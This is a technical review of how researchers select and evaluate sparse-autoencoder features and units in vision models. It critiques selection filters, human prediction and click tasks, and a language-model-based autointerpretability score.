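The table sets out the three selection procedures.

| | Chiaburu and colleagues | Colin and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
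|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each SAE | 12,288 | 3,840 or 7,680 | 16,384 |
| Minimum activity | More than 320 pooled patches | No separate rule | No dead or almost dead features |
| Maximum activity | None | 10% of patches | 0.1% of images (main text) or a frequency of 1% (appendix) |
| Background activation | No limit | No limit | At most 20% |
| Final choice | 200 with the highest average activation | Three most important for each of 559 images | 1,000 at random from those with five valid test pairs |
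| Features selected | 200 | 545 to 1,305 | 1,000 |
| Share of the SAE | 1.6% | 7% to 26% | 6.1% |

The share of features included can also differ between parts of the same study. Colin and colleagues had people locate all the selected features but collected written descriptions for only about 300 per model.

Gu and colleagues also filter out features that lack five valid test pairs, each made up of two similar photographs with very different activations. This could exclude a feature with an obvious meaning, such as one that responds to every komondor and nothing else, because the photographs most similar to a komondor may all show komondors. The thresholds for a valid pair differ between encoders. For DINOv3, the more strongly activating image must reach an activation of 1.0, and the two images must be at least 60 percentile points apart in activation. For SigLIP 2, the limits are 0.1 and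 50 points.

### Filters that prefer opposite features

A feature's average activation over all patches is the share of patches where it is active multiplied by its average activation on those patches. Ranking features by this average can therefore place a frequent, weak feature above a rare, strong one.

| Feature | Patches where active | Average value there | Average over all patches | 10% limit | 1% limit |
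|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred background | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | Removed | Removed |
| Fur | 5% | 3 | 0.15 | Kept | Removed |
| Corded coat | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 | Kept | Kept |

Ranking by average activation puts the blurred background feature first and the corded coat feature last. A density limit of 1% keeps only the corded coat feature. If one team used the ranking and another used the density limit on the same SAE, they could explain two sets of features with no overlap.

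The SAEs of Chiaburu and colleagues contain many dense features. In the vanilla SAEs, the average feature is active on about half of all patches. An average that high means at least 44% of the features exceed the 10% limit used by Colin and colleagues, even if all of those are active on every patch. By the same calculation, at least 10% of the features in the TopK SAEs exceed the limit.

One of the chosen 200 features, from a vanilla SAE, appears to be dense, since none of its 16 actual activations printed in the paper is zero. Gemma, the language model that wrote the explanations, described it as responding to green vegetation. But on a scale from 0 to 10, its activation was 6 on both a leaf and a patch of blue sky with clouds, and 3 on feathers.

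### What 80.5% of 200 features means

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the activations Gemma predicted from a feature's description correlated with the actual ones. With the vanilla SAE, DINOv2 and CUB, the correlation was statistically significant for 161 of the 200 selected features (80.5%). Those 161 are 1.3% of the SAE's 12,288 features, and the study did not test the 12,088 that were not selected.

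The 1.3% is a lower bound on the share of features that would pass, because it assumes that every untested feature would fail. If they all passed, the share would be 99.7%. The test results alone cannot narrow this range, because the 200 tested features were chosen for having the highest average activations. If they had been a random sample, the same result would have implied that roughly 75% to 86% of the SAE's features would pass, or about 9,200 to 10,600 features.

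Gu and colleagues drew a random sample, which does allow a conclusion of this kind, but only about the pool they sampled from. For DINOv3 on NABirds, removing dead and dense features leaves 15,952 features. The background and pair conditions reduce this further, to a number that could be as low as 1,000. Readers need the pool's size to know what share of the SAE a result covers.

The count of 161 also depends on the criterion for passing, which is a correlation between predicted and actual activations that is significant at the 5% level. Each feature has 160 test patches from ten images, so a correlation of about 0.16 is enough. A correlation that weak explains only 2.4% of the variation in the activations. Negative correlations evidently pass as well. With the TopK SAE, the vision transformer and ImageNet, 56.7% of features were significant but the median correlation was 0.05. At most half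 of the features can then have a significant positive correlation, so at least 6% must have a significant negative one. The vanilla SAE's median was 0.35, so probably few of the 161 have negative correlations.

### Filters chosen before and after the result

Any filter limits a reported percentage to the features that pass it, but a filter tuned on the test results can also inflate the percentage. Suppose 1,000 features each have a true prediction accuracy of 60%, and researchers test every one on five pairs of images. By luck, about 337 will score at least four out of five. If the researchers call these the interpretable features and report their accuracy on the same pairs, the figure will be about 85%, even though their accuracy on new pairs would be about 60%.

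The density, background and pair conditions of Gu and colleagues don't create this bias, because they use activations, image similarity and object boxes rather than the evaluator's answers. But *CLIP-Dissect* used raters' judgements to set its minimum score, so the quality of the descriptions above that score needs to be checked on other units.

Some exclusions happen only after the test. Chiaburu and colleagues, for example, left all-zero units out of their averages. For the matching pursuit SAE with SigLIP on CUB, the same rule removed 36 of the 200 features. The other 164 averaged 0.275, but the average would be 0.23 if the 36 counted as zero.

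Researchers can avoid tuning a filter to the result by choosing its cut-off on one set of images and reporting accuracy on another. They can also publish results with and without the filter, as Colin and colleagues did for stability. They trained a second SAE for each model from a different random starting point, and called a feature stable if the second SAE contained a similar direction. This was true of 50% of CLIP's features and 84% of DINOv2's. Keeping only stable features changed the models' median scores for locating features by at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only CLIP and DINOv3, which had been almost level, swapped places in the ranking.

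A reported percentage of interpretable features is usable only if the paper also gives the size of the SAE, the probe dataset, and the number of features left after each filter. Frequency limits need a unit, since a limit of 1% of patches is very different from a limit of 1% of images. The paper must also state how the tested features were chosen from those that remained, what counted as a pass, how often a feature would pass by chance, and how many features gave no valid result. If too many features remain to test them all, a random sample of 200 is enough to estimate their pass rate to within about 7 percentage points.

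## Whether an explanation lets people and models predict the feature

Once researchers have chosen and labelled their features, they still need to find out whether the labels are right. Kalibhat and colleagues put this question to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each feature, three workers saw the cropped strongly activating images, the contrast images and FALCON's six highest-ranked words, and marked the words that were unrelated to the strongly activating images. A word counted as relevant unless at least two of the three marked it. (The main text describes the task the other way round, but the scoring rule makes sense only if workers picked the unrelated words.)

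By this rule, 94.62% of the first-ranked words and 84.23% of all the words were relevant. The paper reports 600 words in total, but its percentages fit 558, or six for each of the 93 features mentioned in its appendix. In the table, precision is the share of the top K words that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant words that appear in the top K. The last column is the recall that a random order would give, K/6.

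| Top K words | Precision | Recall | Recall in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.62% | 18.72% | 16.67% |
| 2 | 92.47% | 36.60% | 33.33% |
| 3 | 88.89% | 52.77% | 50.00% |
| 4 | 86.82% | 68.72% | 66.67% |
| 5 | 85.60% | 84.68% | 83.33% |
| 6 | 84.23% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's introduction highlights a recall of 0.84 for the top five words, but five of the six words picked at random would include 83% of the relevant ones on average. The ranking does contain some information, since the counts behind the percentages imply that 95% of first-ranked words were relevant, compared with 77% of sixth-ranked ones.

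The rule also makes it easy for a word to count as relevant. If each worker had marked a quarter of the words at random, about 84% would still have counted, which makes the precision of 84% less impressive. The workers evidently did better than random marking, since their average agreement was 79% and they rejected low-ranked words more often.

The 84.23% is a share of words, not features, and covers only features that had already received a label. It also comes from the same images FALCON used to find the words. Judging from such images, people would accept "lighthouse" for the hypothetical unit 412, even though the unit responds to red and white bands.

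In a second study, workers compared FALCON with two older methods on 115 features. They were asked to choose the label that best described the strongly activating images but not the contrast images. They chose FALCON's words 86.40% of the time, MILAN's phrase 13.47% and Network Dissection's term 0.12%. This question favors FALCON because it is the only one of the three methods that uses contrast images to remove words. FALCON also offers several words, while Network Dissection offers a single term. Workers had to pick one of the three labels, so they could have chosen one that described the images poorly.

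### Choosing between two images

Borowski and colleagues tested prediction directly by asking people which of two new images activated a feature more strongly. People chose correctly 92% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task for their nine models. Their weakly activating examples were the images with the lowest activations, which were often negative. The participants never saw a label, so the experiment measures what people learn from examples. A short label based on the same images could easily tell them less.

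Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each model. They chose the layer first so that the later layers of convolutional networks, which have more units, would not dominate the sample. Each unit received 30 answers, three for each of ten pairs of test images. They recruited until 63 people per model had passed their quality checks, and based their results on 76,000 of more than 130,000 answers. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a small network that was almost ten years old at the time.

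The average of about 80% correct applies only to extreme responses. For each unit, the researchers reserved the top 180 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images as possible examples and took the strongly activating test images from the next 20. Both the examples and these test images therefore came from the top 0.02% of the unit's activations.

To make the task harder, they repeated it for a ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme test images but the same kind of examples. Accuracy fell sharply with test images from the 99th percentile, even though such an image still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. When people predicted a unit well in the easy version, they did not necessarily predict it well in the harder ones.

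Zimmermann and colleagues consider the harder test fair because each unit's activations form one smooth distribution, without a separate cluster of extreme values. But a smooth distribution does not show that images at different activation levels have the same content. La Rosa and colleagues found units that responded to different things at different activation levels, and activations from several kinds of image can easily combine into a smooth distribution. The drop in accuracy could mean people misunderstood the examples, or that the examples were a poor guide to the unit's weaker responses. Either way, someone who has seen only the top images shouldn't expect to predict the rest.

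### Scoring above chance without informative examples

Colin and colleagues suspected that people could choose correctly without understanding what a unit responds to. They repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation of the unit. Such images reveal little or nothing about what the unit detects, so participants should have scored 50% if they relied on them.

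| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |
| Trials (participants) | 2,480 (62) | 1,840 (46) |

The participants could still use the images with the lowest activations. In one trial, these images show that the unit does not detect corn, so a participant can reject the test image of corn without knowing what the unit does detect.

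ResNet-50 originally scored higher than ViT-B/32, but its score is only 23 percentage points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32's is about 27 points above its baseline. Colin and colleagues therefore conclude that the ranking reverses. That conclusion depends on subtracting the baseline. If we instead divide each model's gain by the distance from its baseline to 100%, the two practically tie, at 58% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/32. The difference between the two baselines alone also has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so sampling error matters too. The control convincingly shows that raw scores are inflated by different amounts in different models, but not which of these two models is easier to understand.

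Ruling out corn isn't entirely a trick either. If corn makes a unit's value strongly negative, a participant who has noticed this has learned something true about the unit. But most labels describe only what makes a unit's value high, so a score that also reflects knowledge of what makes it low will overstate how well people understand what the label describes. Using two similar test images, as Gu and colleagues did, makes it harder to answer by ruling one out, because both usually show the same kind of object.

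### Clicking on a feature and describing it

For their main study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. They recruited about 440 people and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. Each participant saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activate an SAE feature, along with heatmaps showing where the feature responds in the photographs.

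In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap of that photograph. They computed the heatmap with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and let m be the share of pixels with a lower value than the heatmap's average. The score is

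s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1, a click on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the lowest value scores 0. If a feature responds to a small area, the average value might be higher than the values of 80% of the pixels. A click on a pixel that has a higher value than 90% of the others would then score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75.

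Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but the expected score for random clicks varies by heatmap. It is 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.35 for the feature in the example. A more serious problem is that people rarely click at random. Someone who ignored the explanation would probably click on the main object. Because the researchers selected features for their importance in classifying that object, such clicks could score well above 0.5, possibly by different amounts in different models. Repeating the task with uninformative examples would measure this effect, but Colin and colleagues report that control only for the older task.

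In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. *Plausibility* is the average CLIP similarity between a description and small crops around the feature's strongest response in the nine photographs. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model. The click scores in the table are medians on the scale just described, multiplied by 100. They are not percentages of correct answers. The researchers also scored the same clicks using heatmaps computed with a second method, HSIC.

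| Model | Click score (RISE) | Click score (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

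ViT-B did better than all four similarly sized models trained without class labels, on the clicks and on both measures of the descriptions. Colin and colleagues conclude that such general-purpose models are less interpretable than older ones trained on labels. The evidence from the clicks is fairly strong for DINOv2 and SigLIP, which were well behind with both heatmap methods. It is weaker for DINOv3 and CLIP, because with HSIC heatmaps ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtake ViT-S.

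The plausibility results depend less on the measuring tool. Colin and colleagues repeated the calculation with six other image-text models, and ViT-B scored higher than all four general-purpose models every time. Descriptions of SigLIP's features scored lowest even when SigLIP was used for the scoring. The differences are modest, though. Mismatched descriptions score 0.19, and ViT-B's descriptions score 0.083 above that, compared with 0.063 for SigLIP's. Image-text models may also match an object's name to a crop more easily than they match a description of a texture or a layout, which would favour models with more object-like features.

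Nobody in this study used a description to make predictions. Plausibility, like FALCON's ratings, measures whether the words fit the images people had just seen. Colin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that the models they studied cannot reliably measure whether a sentence matches one of their features. The click task does involve a new photograph, but participants worked from example images rather than a label.

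Studies that ask people only whether a feature makes sense can mislead. Confidence ratings alone would have put DINOv2 first, although it came last in the click task and second to last for plausibility.

### What predicts a model's score

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that the higher-scoring models share. The strongest candidate was *locality*, the degree to which a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. They measured it on heatmaps with n pixels as

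H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the heatmap (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. (The paper calls these rank correlations, but a rank correlation of 0.91 is impossible for six models without ties. They are probably ordinary correlations, which one unusual model can change a great deal.)

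Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between localised activation and human accuracy when they compared individual units, although a concentrated response should help by giving people a definite part of the image to look at. Their result is compatible with the correlation across six models, because model averages can correlate even if locality makes little difference within any one model. The studies also used different kinds of feature and different tasks. Colin and colleagues could test the relationship within each model, since they have data on thousands of features, but most features have only a few human responses, so the individual scores would be noisy.

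The researchers are optimistic mainly because of DINOv3. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 in the click task. The two models also differ in other ways, including their training images and patch size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

The second property was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On THINGS, a collection of human similarity judgements, this agreement correlated at about 0.85 with all three interpretability measures. On a second collection, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not statistically significant. The interpretability measures showed no consistent relationship with agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, or with the overlap between the image regions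 that people and models rely on.

Colin and colleagues also found no significant relationship between interpretability and performance in classification, segmentation (outlining the objects and regions in a picture) or deciding which patches belong to the same object. They describe interpretability and capability as independent, but six models are too few to establish this. With six, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. For segmentation, the correlations with the three measures were −0.54, −0.77 and −0.69. These are too uncertain to prove that better models are harder to understand, but they give little reason to think that interpretability and segmentation performance are unrelated. Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine models, using example photographs as explanations, and also found no dependence of interpretability on classification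 accuracy, but their models' scores covered only a narrow range.

### Letting a language model make the predictions

Human experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. The Autointerpretability Score, which Chiaburu and colleagues adapted from language-model research, replaces the participants with a language model. It involves five steps:

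1. They select the ten images with the highest average activation for the feature and divide each into a 4-by-4 grid.
2. LLaVA, a multimodal model, describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Gemma, a language model, reads the descriptions for five of the images together with the activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence label.
4. Gemma then reads the label and the descriptions for the other five images and five random ones, and predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares.
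5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Unlike the click task, this procedure tests a written label on images that Gemma did not use to write it. But Gemma does not receive the images themselves, so it can use a visual property only if LLaVA's text includes it. A low score may mean that LLaVA left out the relevant detail, that Gemma wrote a poor label, or that Gemma predicted badly from a good one. For the same SAE, with DINOv2 and bird photographs, the average score was 0.20 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter one, and 0.33 with an even larger one.

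Inaccurate predictions can still score high, because a correlation isn't affected by differences in scale. The feature that Gemma labelled as green vegetation scored 0.76, although it was also quite active on blue sky. In the partial results that Chiaburu and colleagues print, Gemma predicted 9 for several squares where the activation was 5, and 0 for squares where it was 1 or 2.

The choice of test images may also make the task too easy. In the printed part of that example, the first six squares all have activations of 4 or 5, even the one that shows a bird's head, and the last five have activations of 1 or 2. If a feature is moderately active all over its top images and weak all over the random ones, a label only has to identify the right images to score well. For example, "lighthouse" would score well as a label for a stripe feature if the test images were a striped lighthouse and a dog.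 Calculating the correlation separately within each image would show whether the label also predicts where the feature responds.

As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled LLaVA's descriptions among the squares. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on the descriptions' content. Another control would be to swap labels between features. If Gemma predicted almost as well with another feature's label, the score would be little evidence that the label is specific to its feature. This seems worth checking, since Chiaburu and colleagues note that most of the frequent words in Gemma's labels are rather generic.

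### How far people agree with the automated score

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared Gemma with people. For each feature, participants saw five images with the activations printed on them, wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, and predicted the activations for ten more images. To keep the task manageable, the researchers reduced the scale to three levels and used only two features, one for branches and one for water. Even so, the survey took 25 minutes on average.

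| Feature | Gemma's score | Average score of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

For each image, the researchers then compared Gemma's score with the participants' average. They left out six of the 20 images because the feature was inactive everywhere in them. Across the other 14, the correlation was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be weak or very strong.

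Even a precise correlation across these 14 images would not show whether researchers can use the score to tell which *features* people understand, because the images come from only two features, both easy to name. A useful check would need dozens of features, including many with low scores, to show whether people find those confusing.

The researchers' selection of participants also makes the features look clearer than they may be. Of the 21 people who took part, the researchers excluded five whose explanations for both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". This makes sense for a study of how well people predict once they have found a meaning, but it leaves out evidence about interpretability, since almost a quarter of the participants failed to find a meaning in two features that most of the others recognised.

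The automated score is still useful for comparing large numbers of labels under the same conditions. But until a larger human study supports the score, a value of 0.35 means only that Gemma's predictions account for about 12% of the variation in the activations, not that people understand 35% of the features.

### Are models trained on labels easier to understand?

Kalibhat and colleagues found that only 0.68% of the units in a ResNet-50 trained on labels passed their minimum count, far fewer than in any of the self-supervised models. In the click task, by contrast, a vision transformer trained on labels came first. The studies measured different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

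| | Minimum count | Two-image choice | Click task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on labels | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| Features examined | All 2,048 units of the final representation | Units from many layers | SAE features of the last representation |
| Selection | None | 84 at random | Most important for ImageNet classes, without dense features |
| Test | More than 10 images above α | People choose the stronger image | People click where the feature responds |
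| Result | 0.68% of units pass | 83% correct, baseline 60% | Median score of 86, where 50 is an average pixel |

The two results for ResNet-50 are the most revealing because they come from the same type of network. If fewer than 1% of its units had a recognisable meaning, people could hardly have scored 23 points above the baseline on a random sample. The comparison isn't exact, because the sample included units from earlier layers, but it strongly suggests that a unit can fall short of the minimum count and still be fairly predictable.

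The click task may also favour models trained on labels. Colin and colleagues chose features that help a classifier tell ImageNet classes apart, and they trained every SAE on ImageNet photographs. Training on labels should produce features that suit this selection. DINOv3, CLIP and the others learned from different and much broader image collections, so some of their clearest features may have nothing to do with ImageNet classes. Colin and colleagues suggest that these models have developed "superhuman" features that are useful to the model but hard for people to grasp. A mismatch between the test images and what the models have learned would explain the results equally well.

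The automated score is higher for DINOv2 and SigLIP, which did worst on the click task, than for ViT, a type of model that researchers normally train on labels. Averaged over the nine combinations of SAE type and image collection that Chiaburu and colleagues tested, the score is 0.26 for DINOv2, 0.23 for SigLIP and 0.19 for ViT. The results of the two tasks could differ because Chiaburu and colleagues tested the 200 features with the highest average activation, or because of the SAEs, the photographs or the prediction task.

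Zimmermann and colleagues offer a closer match, because they tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each in a version trained on ImageNet labels and a version trained as part of CLIP. They found little difference between models overall. But in the CLIP versions, people did better on later layers than on earlier ones, so a study of only the final layer could rank the models differently from one that covers all layers. None of the nine models learned from images alone, so the experiment provides no evidence about SimCLR or DINO.

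No study has yet compared human predictions for supervised and self-supervised models with the same architecture and training images. The ResNet-50s that Kalibhat and colleagues examined would suit this comparison well because they all learned from ImageNet. Researchers could draw units at random from each model, include some that fail the minimum count, and test people on images from the 99th percentile as well as the very top. They would also need to repeat the test with uninformative examples for each model, because the baseline might differ.
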